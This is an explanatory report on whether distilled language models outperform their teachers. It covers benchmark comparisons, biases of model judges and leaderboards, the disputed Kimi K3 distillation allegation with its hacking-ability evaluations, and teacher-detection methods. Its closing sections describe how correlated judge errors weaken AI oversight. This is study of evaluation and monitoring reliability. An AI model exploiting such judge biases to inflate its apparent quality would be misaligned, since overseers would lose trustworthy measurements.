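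Jiang and colleagues think the risk is greatest when a short answer leaves most of the explanation unchecked and the student can imitate an expert's manner without having the expert's knowledge. On this view, Mistral-7B improved because it still had basic medical competence to learn, and school science was safe because its explanations are short and closely tied to the answer. This is plausible, but they based it on a handful of cases that differ in several ways.

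The team doesn't count the maths result as a repeat of the medical finding, because Kimi flagged a larger share of the teacher's maths steps (8.8%) than of the original student's. But the student's step error rate rose by about two-thirds, proportionally as much as on the medical questions, while its accuracy barely changed. So explanations may get worse outside medicine too.

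## Students that beat their teachers against an answer key

Some students beat their teachers on tests scored against known answers, but most of these leads are small or limited to one kind of task. The winning student usually had something beyond its teacher's ordinary answers, such as checks against correct solutions, practice at the exact task, or several teachers. Students of a much larger teacher more often close part of the gap than overtake the teacher.

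### Specialists against general models

Named entity recognition means finding names in a text and labelling each by type, such as a person, a drug or a company. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *UniversalNER*, had ChatGPT label about 46,000 passages from a broad text collection and fine-tuned LLaMA on the results. They compared these students with ChatGPT on 43 existing datasets with known labels, from nine fields including medicine, law and finance. The score was

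$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of a model's labels that are right and $R$ is the share of the correct labels that it finds. A label counts only if the type and the exact words both match. The student with 7 billion parameters scored 41.7 and the one with 13 billion scored 43.4, while ChatGPT scored 34.9.

Results for seven of the datasets show how uneven the lead was:

| Subject | ChatGPT | Student, 7 billion | Student, 13 billion |
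|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 5.3 | 42.4 | 48.7 |
| Restaurants | 32.8 | 31.7 | 36.2 |
| Artificial intelligence | 52.4 | 53.5 | 54.2 |
| Literature | 39.8 | 59.4 | 60.9 |
| Music | 66.6 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Politics | 68.5 | 60.8 | 61.4 |
| Science | 67.0 | 61.1 | 63.5 |
| Average | 47.5 | 53.4 | 55.6 |

Without the movie dataset, the smaller student's lead falls from 5.9 points to 0.7. ChatGPT beat both students on music, politics and science. Its score of 5.3 on movies probably reflects confusion about the labels more than an inability to find film titles.

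Zhou and colleagues also added training questions that weren't in ChatGPT's labels. These asked about types of name that were absent from the passage, and the right answer was an empty list. Without them, the smaller student averaged 31.5 on the seven datasets, 16 points below ChatGPT. The students had also practised the exact question format, whereas ChatGPT answered a prompt from an earlier study. A better prompt or worked examples might have raised its score. A LLaMA model of the same size, trained only on human labels from other datasets, averaged 57.2, so beating the teacher was easier here than matching ordinary supervised training.

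Earlier projects also paired a narrow student with a general teacher. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021), a "critic" model filtered GPT-3's commonsense statements before a smaller model trained on them. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) reports that small models, each trained for one task, outperformed Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. PaLM had only a few worked examples in its prompt, so the students' advantage came at least partly from training on the task.

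A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM also scored slightly higher than the 540-billion-parameter version after training on the larger model's answers. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) reports that the smaller model scored 57.4% on the school maths problems of GSM8K, against 56.5% for the larger model before any such training. The test has about 1,300 questions, so that lead could easily be chance.

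### phi-4 and GPT-4o

Microsoft's phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on two well-known benchmarks. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe GPT-4o as its teacher and compare the two on 13 tests. These are seven of the results:

| Test | phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 80.4 | 74.6 |
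| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice in many subjects) | 70.4 | 73.0 |
| HumanEval (small programs) | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.0 | 39.4 |
| Arena-Hard (graded by a model) | 75.4 | 75.6 |

phi-4 was behind on the other six as well. Its near tie on Arena-Hard may owe something to its training, part of which used about 850,000 pairs of answers, most of them ranked by GPT-4o for accuracy, style and detail.

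The comparison on GPQA and MATH seems fair. Both models got the same prompts and the same temperature, and neither wrote the very long reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1. Leaked test questions probably don't explain the lead in maths. Phi-4 scored higher than some much larger frontier models on the November 2024 AMC contests, which took place after the team had collected all the training data. The GPQA questions were original when written, so they shouldn't have been on ordinary web pages.

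Phi-4 had many sources of information besides GPT-4o. The team gathered tens of millions of problems and solutions from websites and existing datasets. When a problem lacked a reliable solution, the team generated several and chose the answer by majority vote. It also ran programs against tests.

In a further stage, the team sampled many continuations from different points in a solution and counted how many reached the known answer. A token became a training example if it sharply changed that share. In one problem, GPT-4o started with a 31% chance of success, and individual tokens moved the chance by 20 percentage points or more. Because Abdin and colleagues combined voting, checking and specialised practice, it is hard to say how much each contributed to the student's lead.

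The same approach was much less useful for learning facts. The team trained a trial model with 13 billion parameters on synthetic text alone. It scored 4.9 points higher than phi-4's predecessor on MATH but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

### Overshooting a teacher of the same size

A student can also beat its teacher by exaggerating what the teacher learned. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make two teachers from Qwen3-4B, one for maths and one for programming. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token.

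Ordinary on-policy distillation made the student about as good as its teacher. To go further, the team aimed for

$$\log \pi_{\text{student}}=\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}+(\lambda-1)\left(\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}-\log \pi_{\text{original}}\right)$$

up to a constant, where each $\pi$ is the probability that a model gives to an answer. With $\lambda=1$ the student copies the teacher. A larger $\lambda$ pushes it further in the direction that reinforcement learning had moved the teacher. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the original model gives the first one 20% of the time and the teacher 40%. With $\lambda=1.25$, the student should give it about 46% of the time.

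These are the averages over four sets of contest problems in maths and three programming tests:

| Model | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student, $\lambda=1$ | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student, $\lambda=1.25$ | 48.0 | 62.1 |

To check whether the maths teacher had stopped training too early, the team gave it another 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Its score rose to 46.9, still below the student's score after 50 steps of distillation. Leaked questions shouldn't favour either model much, because both started from the same model.

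The margins are small, though. More than half of the student's total lead in maths came from AIME 2024, which has 30 questions. The team also picked 1.25 after trying several values on these tests, and 1.5 could make the student worse. In another run with the same value, one student learned from both teachers and outscored each teacher in that teacher's subject, at 47.7 and 62.0. Students trained this way wrote longer answers than their teachers, so they used more computation per question.

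The method didn't produce a win over a larger teacher. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher that scored 59.7 in maths, the same student reached 45.3. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the size of such shortfalls for three other teachers, using

$$\frac{\text{student}-\text{starting model}}{\text{teacher}-\text{starting model}}$$

The three students began as the same model and recovered 80%, 26% and 9% of their teachers' advantage on maths contests, where 100% would mean matching the teacher. The student that recovered 80% had the weakest teacher, though the teachers also differed in other ways.

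### Several teachers and a known answer

In *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding*, Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026) had three teachers write each solution together. At every step, each teacher proposed a continuation. A scoring model, given the correct final answer, estimated how likely that answer was after each proposal, and the procedure kept the four most promising partial solutions. The team then trained a student with 32 billion parameters on the solutions to 817 maths problems produced this way.

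| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 71.6 | 53.8 |
| Best of the three teachers | 78.9 | 67.9 |
| Student, three teachers | 79.6 | 70.2 |
| Student, one teacher (QwQ-32B) | 75.8 | 64.4 |
| QwQ-32B itself | 77.9 | 66.7 |

The student's lead over its best teacher is less than one question on each 30-question test. Averaging over 16 attempts makes the scores more precise, but a different set of questions could still reverse the order. Smaller students with 7 and 14 billion parameters still scored below the best teacher. The student also started as a copy of one of the three teachers, so it was not really a weaker model learning from stronger, unrelated ones.

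Using known answers seems to have mattered more than using several teachers. When Yun and colleagues picked complete solutions at random, the student scored 69.0 on AIME 2024, lower than before training. Choosing steps by the probability of the correct answer raised this to 79.6. The single-teacher version used the same kind of selection and improved on the starting model but didn't beat its teacher.

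### A model as its own teacher

A win is easier to define in self-distillation, since the teacher is an earlier version of the student. In the coding experiment by Zhang, Bai and colleagues, all six models improved after training on their own unchecked programs, gaining 2.1 to 12.9 points on the main test. That test has only 131 problems, but the model with the largest gain also rose from 45.8% to 54.3% on a separate set of 374.

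Training on correct programs wasn't essential to this gain. In one run, the team sampled training texts at such a high temperature that about 62% contained no usable code and many turned into gibberish. The resulting model still solved up to 48.1% of the main test's problems, compared with 42.4% before training. That score was the best from 100 combinations of training length and temperature, but 62 of the 100 beat the original model. This fits the team's view that training mainly changes how the model chooses among tokens.

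For other programming tasks, checking does seem necessary. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* compares two filters, a strict one that tests whether a program launches and a lenient one that tests whether it builds. Only the strict filter produced a gain over the control. More practice on good code wasn't enough, since training on extra copies of correct reference programs made the model slightly worse.

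Results in maths are mixed. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trained models to give more weight to answers they were already likely to produce. One model's accuracy on AIME doubled from 7.1% to 14.2%. Scoring candidate answers with the student's own probabilities worked at least as well as scoring them with a teacher four times its size. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found almost no change for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which averaged 48.5% on four sets of contest problems before training and between 48.3% and 50.0% afterwards, depending on the settings.

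### What the teacher could do with more attempts

The maths and coding comparisons above measure accuracy on a single attempt, sometimes averaged over many attempts for precision. A teacher allowed more attempts could often solve more problems. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), the teacher solved 67.4% of AIME 2026 problems on an average attempt, but 90.0% at least once in 48 attempts. Distillation raised the students' average accuracy, but no student's single-attempt accuracy on any benchmark exceeded the share of problems its starting model had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts.

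Solving a problem once in 48 attempts is only useful if something can identify the right attempt, so a student that gets it right the first time has an advantage. But a test of which model is more capable should give both the same number of attempts.

Some students keep their lead when models get several attempts at each problem. One model in *Sharpen Without Search* solved 31.7% of AIME problems within four attempts after training, compared with 13.3% before. The largest gain in the coding experiment was bigger with five attempts (53.5% to 71.6%) than with one. Neither result fits the idea that distillation only makes a model repeat its most common answers.

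### Students that were already ahead

In one of the pretraining experiments by Lu and Liu, a teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, averaged 37.8% on 15 benchmarks. A student with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens, averaged 40.1% when trained without a teacher. Distillation improved its scores by about 1.3% on average, which would bring it to roughly 40.6%. About 2.3 points of the distilled student's 2.8-point lead over the teacher came from its larger size and longer training.

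The two causes are easier to separate when the teacher has the same size and training as the student. Such a teacher averaged 39.9%, and its student reached roughly 40.7%, compared with 40.1% without distillation. The best results came from giving the teacher's predictions a fairly low weight relative to real text. Lu and Liu chose the best of six weights for each type of evaluation, so part of this small gain may come from that choice.

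Stronger teachers helped more, up to a point, but the student scored lower than they did. The strongest teacher, with 8 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, averaged 46.6%, while its student reached about 41.2%.

### Gains outside the training task

A lead on one answer key usually doesn't extend far beyond that task. phi-4's losses on factual questions and exact instructions are the clearest sign of this. The coding experiment also tested five of its self-distilled models on tasks unlike the competitive programming they had practised. The scores before and after training were:

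| Model | Maths (AIME 2024) | Shell commands | Working out a program's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.7 → 0.3 | 25.3 → 29.1 | 33.9 → 38.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 61.3 → 55.0 | 47.5 → 31.7 | 85.5 → 86.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 85.0 → 84.3 | 41.1 → 38.6 | 43.0 → 52.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 77.3 → 78.9 | 51.3 → 50.6 | 90.3 → 91.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 91.3 → 90.6 | 52.5 → 50.6 | 94.4 → 92.5 |

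The two larger models changed by no more than 2 points, so they kept their other skills but gained little. The smaller ones had bigger gains and losses. Llama's maths score fell sharply because it often replied with a block of code instead of a number. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed for any of the five models.

Some training carries over to tasks the student hasn't practised. The student that learned maths from three teachers improved from 87.3% to 95.2% on questions about tables. But training on whole solutions from just one of the teachers lowered the starting model's score to 80.5%. These figures compare the student with its starting model, which was also the weakest teacher on AIME, so they don't show that it beat the two stronger teachers.

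The students in *UniversalNER* worked across many subjects but on only one kind of task. The main version sometimes missed names when the question used a different phrase for the same type. The broadest gain over an equal teacher comes from the pretraining experiments. On text from the same source as its training data, the student predicted the next token about as well as its teacher. On 11 other collections, including mathematics, code and legal text, its perplexity was about 3% lower than the teacher's.

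## Leaderboards and models in public use

Many people learn from public leaderboards that a small model has caught up with a large one. Some leaderboards use a model as the judge, and others count human votes. The two kinds rank models in nearly the same order, but a single model's rank can differ by several places between them. The evidence linking such gaps to preference leakage comes from only four models. In a more recent test, changing the judge changed which model came first. For many commercial models, outsiders don't know which model was the teacher, so they can't tell which judges are related.

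### A model's ranking and the voters' ranking

On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge, so a win rate above 50% means that it preferred another model's answers to its own. After the length correction, the leaderboard's rank correlation with the ranking by voters on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) was 0.98. Li and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.967 between Arena-Hard and LMArena's harder prompts.

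A correlation that high still leaves room for individual models to be misplaced. If $n$ models appear on both lists, $d$ is the difference between a model's two positions, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation, then

$$\text{average of } d^2=\frac{(1-\rho)(n^2-1)}{6}$$

With a rank correlation of 0.98, a model's two ranks typically differ by 2.9 places (root-mean-square) among 50 models, or 1.7 among 30. A few models can differ by much more without affecting the correlation much, and these may well be small models tuned towards a judge's preferences. The Mistral model that ranked above a GPT-4 entry until the length correction was a small model tuned in this way.

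A gap between the two leaderboards can also come from differences other than the judge. AlpacaEval compares each model with a single opponent on 805 fixed prompts, whereas LMArena pairs many models with one another on prompts written by its visitors. A student that does well on AlpacaEval's prompts and badly on the visitors' would rank lower on LMArena even if GPT-4 Turbo and the voters judged answers the same way.

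### Three Vicunas and GPT-4

Li and colleagues looked for preference leakage outside the laboratory by comparing each model's position on LMArena with its position on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge. GPT-4 Preview, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, ranked 1.00 place higher on AlpacaEval 2.0. Three Vicuna models, with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, ranked 1.33 places higher on average. Li and colleagues took the first figure as a sign of self-preference and the second as a sign of preference leakage, and concluded that leakage had the larger effect.

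These numbers are too small to support that conclusion. The three Vicunas gained four places in total, and if they had gained three, the two effects would have been equal. Both shifts are smaller than the typical difference of 2.9 places calculated above for 50 models. An average over three independent models would have a standard error of about 1.7 places, which is more than the Vicuna effect. The uncertainty is probably larger than that, because the Vicunas are versions of one model with similar training and their ranks are likely to shift together.

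Li and colleagues also have no comparison group, because they don't report how far models unrelated to GPT-4 moved. Among models that appear on both leaderboards, the shifts in rank must add up to zero, so whenever some models rise, others fall. If half of the unrelated models also rose by a place or two, the Vicunas' gain would mean nothing. The team describes the leaderboards as case studies and explains that regrading every entry with other judges would have cost too much.

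Even at face value, the result has little bearing on whether students beat their teachers. GPT-4 and the Vicunas both rose, and the Vicunas rose only a third of a place more than GPT-4. The Vicunas' actual teacher was ChatGPT, and the comparison has no figure for ChatGPT. The controlled experiments with students of different teachers are much better evidence that preference leakage exists.

### Why human votes are not a clean reference

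LMArena ranks models by what its visitors prefer on the prompts they happen to write, which is not the same as ranking them by quality. Suppose a student wins 55% of casual conversations against its teacher and 40% of technical ones. Its overall win rate is 52% if 80% of the prompts are casual, but 46% if only 40% are. The winner therefore depends on who visits the site, even if every vote is honest and well informed.

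Voters also favor long, formatted answers to some extent, as model judges do, so a student with its teacher's style but less of its knowledge could rank high on both kinds of leaderboard.

Developers can also choose what they submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that selective testing distorts LMArena's ranking. The size of the distortion depends on how much the submitted versions differ. If a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, each rated with a standard error of 8 points, and publishes only the best result, that rating will be about 12 points too high on average. On the Elo scale, a 12-point lead implies an expected win rate of 51.7% instead of 50%. If the versions differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 30 points, choosing the best adds about 46 points, which implies a win rate of 56.6%. Voters do prefer that version, but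 it may be no better at anything else. A teacher entered in only one version would be at a disadvantage.

Paid raters can also be unreliable. In *ProactBench*, Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) had eight people compare pairs of answers. Most strongly preferred the same kind of answer, but one rater preferred the other kind 80% of the time, after spending a median of 20 seconds on each pair. The team had decided in advance that careful reading needed at least 60 seconds, and it could identify this rater because its software timed every item.

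### A change of judge in ProactBench

The main part of *ProactBench* shows how much a ranking can depend on the judge when the test stays fixed. The benchmark measures whether a model notices needs that a user has implied but not stated. It has 198 scripted conversations with 624 scored turns. At each scored turn, the judge grades the model's reply as a pass, half credit or a fail, using a rubric written beforehand. GPT-5.4 wrote the rubrics and was the original judge, and a related model, GPT-5.5, ranked first overall.

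To check for favouritism, Harfi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 judge seven of the models again on 50 of the conversations. These are the overall scores out of 100:

| Model | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Kimi K2.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2 | 63.7 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.1 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.7 | 53.4 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8 | 63.3 | 59.3 |
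| Kimi K2.6 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.5 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49.1 | 53.1 | 52.5 |

GPT-5.5 came first with the GPT judge, second with Claude and third with Kimi. Qwen3.5-397B came first with Claude and Kimi, though its lead with Claude was less than a point. None of these leads is secure, because each score has a 95% interval of roughly 6 or 7 points either way.

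GPT-5.5, Claude and Kimi each got their highest score from the judge in their own family. That score exceeded the average from the other two judges by 7.5 points for GPT-5.5, 4.8 for Claude and 7.2 for Kimi. The mean gap was 6.5 points, close to the 6.7 points that Awuni and colleagues found for other model families. General leniency doesn't explain the gap, because the three judges' average scores for the four models unrelated to any of them were within about 2 points of each other.

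Gains of this size can move a small model past a large one. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.7, but with Claude as the judge, it scored 9.9 points lower. Its rank also depended on the conversations used. When Harfi and colleagues rebuilt 20 of them, using GPT-5.5 instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate the assistant's earlier turns, Qwen3.5-9B fell from first to seventh on one of the three kinds of scored turn and from first to fourth on another.

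GPT-5.5 kept one of its leads with every judge. This lead was at the end of a conversation, when the user has signalled that the task is finished and the model can either sign off politely or add something useful based on an earlier detail. For instance, if a user mentions loading a car for an event, a good reply might suggest packing first whatever they will need last. GPT-5.5 led the second-best model on these turns by 25.5 points with GPT as judge, 8.2 with Claude and 5.0 with Kimi.

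The lead shrank because GPT-5.5's score fell. GPT-5.4 gave it 52.9 and Claude gave it 35.7, while both gave about 27 to Qwen3.5-397B, the runner-up both times, so Claude was not simply a stricter judge on these turns. Harfi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 mildly favors its own style, and they regard the smaller leads as the safer estimates.

Even those may be too generous, because all three judges used the same rubrics. The rubrics reflect GPT-5.4's standards for a good reply, which GPT-5.5 may share more than other models do. A check with human raters offers limited reassurance. The raters' majority verdict matched GPT-5.4's exactly on 29 of 45 replies and was one step away on another 13, with the best agreement on end-of-conversation turns. But the raters used the same rubrics too, and only 12 of the 60 replies in the original sample came from GPT-5.5, too few to show whether GPT-5.4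 overrates GPT-5.5's replies.

None of the seven models in the table is documented as a student of another, so this is evidence about related judges in general. It also depends on Claude and Kimi being independent of the other models, which is hard to confirm.

### Kimi K3 and a disputed teacher

Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, released in mid-July 2026, shows how difficult that can be. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that within a week of the release, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, repeated the charge.

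Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several AI researchers criticized the officials for giving no evidence. They also argued that a model's outputs aren't copyrighted, which concerns whether distillation is theft, not whether it happened. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, disputed that it had happened. He said that Fable 5 became public on July 1 and K3 came out on July 15, and that nobody could train a new frontier model in two weeks.

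Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dates from June 9, about five weeks before K3's release, which is a longer gap than Xian implied. His point still counts against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable's text, but it doesn't rule out a late round of fine-tuning, which can be short. The US agencies' advisory in September repeated the allegation, but K3's lineage remains in dispute. Claude is a related judge for K3 if the allegation is true, but may be a reasonable independent judge if it is false.

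A test without a model judge avoids this problem. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It included ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model's score depends on how far it gets towards taking control of the target. K3 scored 32.2% and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

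K3 never reached full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models did so in 20 on average. The other part was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading US models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two most reliable finished in six and seven of ten attempts. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

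The result still doesn't show whether K3 learned from Claude. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation explains K3's weakness. This is plausible because the public versions of the US models have safeguards, which the institutes switched off for the test. Anyone collecting text from a public version would get fewer examples of working attacks, so a student could copy much of its teacher's ability but little of its hacking skill. But a model that hadn't copied another model could also be weak at hacking, so the low score is poor evidence for either explanation.

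It also can't show how K3 compares with its alleged teacher, because the published averages are for unnamed US models, which may or may not include Fable 5. Hacking is also only one skill. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.5 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, by 89.6 to 85.0, but passed 7.4% of the end-of-conversation turns in *ProactBench*, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.5. When CAISI evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, it also tested software engineering, science and mathematics. For K3, the institutes ran only a selection of hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

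### Kimi K3's successor

Later results make the July gap look temporary. In October Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Franzen (2026) describes in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* as K3 with further training. The model outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That is broader evidence than a hacking test, but beating an OpenAI model doesn't show that Moonshot's models had overtaken Anthropic's.

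Moonshot also deliberately limited the new model's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The Next Web reports that this lowered the model's score on one test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for K3 (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). K3.1 Pro's hacking scores therefore probably understate what the same training methods could have produced.

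Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that the two models performed equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had announced Mythos 5 in June, together with Fable 5, and by December it was no longer the company's best model, so Moonshot had caught up only with the June frontier. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, which suggests that K3's low scores in July were due more to its training up to then than to a fixed limit of the underlying model. The new result doesn't show whose text, if anyone's, was used in the extra training.

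## What an independent test would have to show

A convincing test would compare the student with its actual teacher under equal conditions. The student would have to score higher on questions with known answers, and experts would have to prefer its answers without knowing which model wrote them. Model judges can do most of the grading, as long as people grade a random sample large enough to measure the judges' bias. Adding more model judges is a poor substitute for human grading, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

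### The design

Each requirement removes a way in which a student could appear to beat its teacher without being better:

| Requirement | False explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| The actual teacher takes the test, with the same prompts, sampling settings and number of attempts | The student beat some other model, an older version or a badly configured teacher |
| The student's base model takes it too | The test can't separate strong models from weak ones, or the student was ahead before distillation |
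| The developers train the student several times | One training run was lucky |
| The judges are unrelated to teacher and student | The judge rewards a familiar style or shared mistakes |
| The report gives each judge's result separately | One judge's favouritism produced the average |
| Judges also compare the answers in plain formatting and at equal length | The student's answers are longer or tidier |
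| Some questions have an answer key | Judges prefer answers that are no more accurate |
| Experts grade a random sample without knowing the source | Judges and untrained raters missed confident errors |
| Some tasks are unlike the training data | The student practised one kind of question |
| The team fixes the prompts, main comparison and exclusions beforehand | The team picked the most favourable result |

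Some claims need only part of this list. To show that a student labels names in text better than its teacher, a team needs the teacher, an answer key and enough examples, but no judge. A claim that the student is better overall needs the whole list.

Equal settings can still be unfair, because one temperature may suit the student and not the teacher. It would be better for the team to tune both models on prompts separate from the test's, with the same number of tries for each. The source of the rubric matters as well as the choice of judge. In *ProactBench*, for example, every judge used GPT-5.4's rubrics. Since a length correction can remove credit for real merit, the team should publish the result with and without it.

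Awuni and colleagues show how to plan an analysis in advance. Before starting theirs, they split their 200 prompts into 134 for exploration and 66 for confirmation. They also set a rule for excluding model families, which removed Falcon because its judge declared a tie 88.5% of the time. Without such rules, a team can find a reason to drop an inconvenient result after seeing it.

### Finding out who the teacher was

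Testers can only choose unrelated judges if they know whose text the student learned from, and developers don't always say. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, identify the teacher by comparing the student with an earlier model from the same line. They collect answers from several candidate teachers and give each candidate the score

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ell_{\text{student}}(y_i)-\ell_{\text{earlier}}(y_i)\right]$$

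where $\ell(y_i)$ is the average log-probability per token that a model assigns to the candidate's $i$-th answer. The candidate with the highest score is the likeliest teacher. The subtraction is essential, because some text is easy for any model to predict. Without it, the method never identified two of the three teachers in the team's own experiments.

With the subtraction, the method identified the correct teacher from four candidates for all 19 students the team had trained. It also identified the correct teacher from ten candidates for all seven public students of DeepSeek-R1. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

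In those tests the true teacher was always among the candidates. It is harder to decide whether any of the candidates taught the student at all. The team's basic rule is to report distillation when the top candidate leads the second by more than a threshold, and its accuracy depends on where the threshold comes from:

| Threshold set on | Tested on | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Other students of the same teachers | Students the method hadn't seen | 82.9% |
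| Students of other teachers | Students of a teacher it hadn't seen | 60.5% |
| The team's own students | Public students of DeepSeek-R1 | 53.6% |
| Six public students of DeepSeek-R1 | The seventh | 92.9% |

The true teacher was among the candidates in half of the cases, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The method is good at recognising another student of a known teacher but poor at recognising students of a new teacher. A stricter version of the rule detected only one of the seven students taught by Llama 3.3, which doesn't write out long reasoning before answering.

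Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle. When Rawat and colleagues removed DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and kept only its final answers, the method failed to identify the teacher of any of the public students. Many commercial models don't show their full reasoning, so the method may fail for some of the teachers that matter most. It also requires a suitable earlier model and access to the probabilities that both models assign to text. The team tested students with a single teacher in the last stage of training, whereas real models may have several. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a judge is unrelated. If testers seriously suspect that a judge is related, they should use a different one.

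### Why a mixed panel is not enough

Two judges that are unrelated to the student can still disagree widely. In *Reliability-Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low-Resource Abstractive Summarization*, Sumit, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained a small student to summarise Bangla text. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the same 1,000 summaries for invented content. GPT-5.2 found it in none, and Claude found it in 25.5%. The paper also reports the average, 12.8%, which matches neither judge's result.

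Five annotators then graded 200 of the summaries, including 100 on which the judges had disagreed. On those 100, the annotators agreed with Claude 84% of the time and with GPT-5.2 38% of the time (they could agree with both). The annotators were co-authors of the paper, but they graded blind and the gap is large, so GPT-5.2 was probably much too lenient. Neither judge graded the teacher's summaries, so it isn't clear whether the choice of judge would change which model scores better. A judge that found no errors would score the two models equally on this measure, even if one made up far more than the other.

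A larger panel would have shown that GPT-5.2 was the outlier, but it can't reveal a bias that all its members share. Suppose three judges each add 4 points to a student's win rate because of its style, and one of them adds another 6 because it is related to the student. The panel's average is then 6 points too high. Reporting each judge's results separately would reveal the related judge, but nothing in the verdicts would reveal the 4 points that all three add.

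There is good evidence that judges do share errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' mistakes are with

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Nine judge models then marked other models' answers to hard exam questions without seeing the answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after accounting for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65).

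Goel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. The bias toward similar models also appeared across model families, so an unrelated judge could still give a student credit for its teacher's mistakes. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which suggests that independent judges may get harder to find.

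Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much a panel loses in this way. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $r$, the panel is worth about

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent votes. Nine judges from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. By the same formula, three judges are worth 1.7, and no number of judges with this correlation could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to produce less than one such case. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better on all three sets of items.

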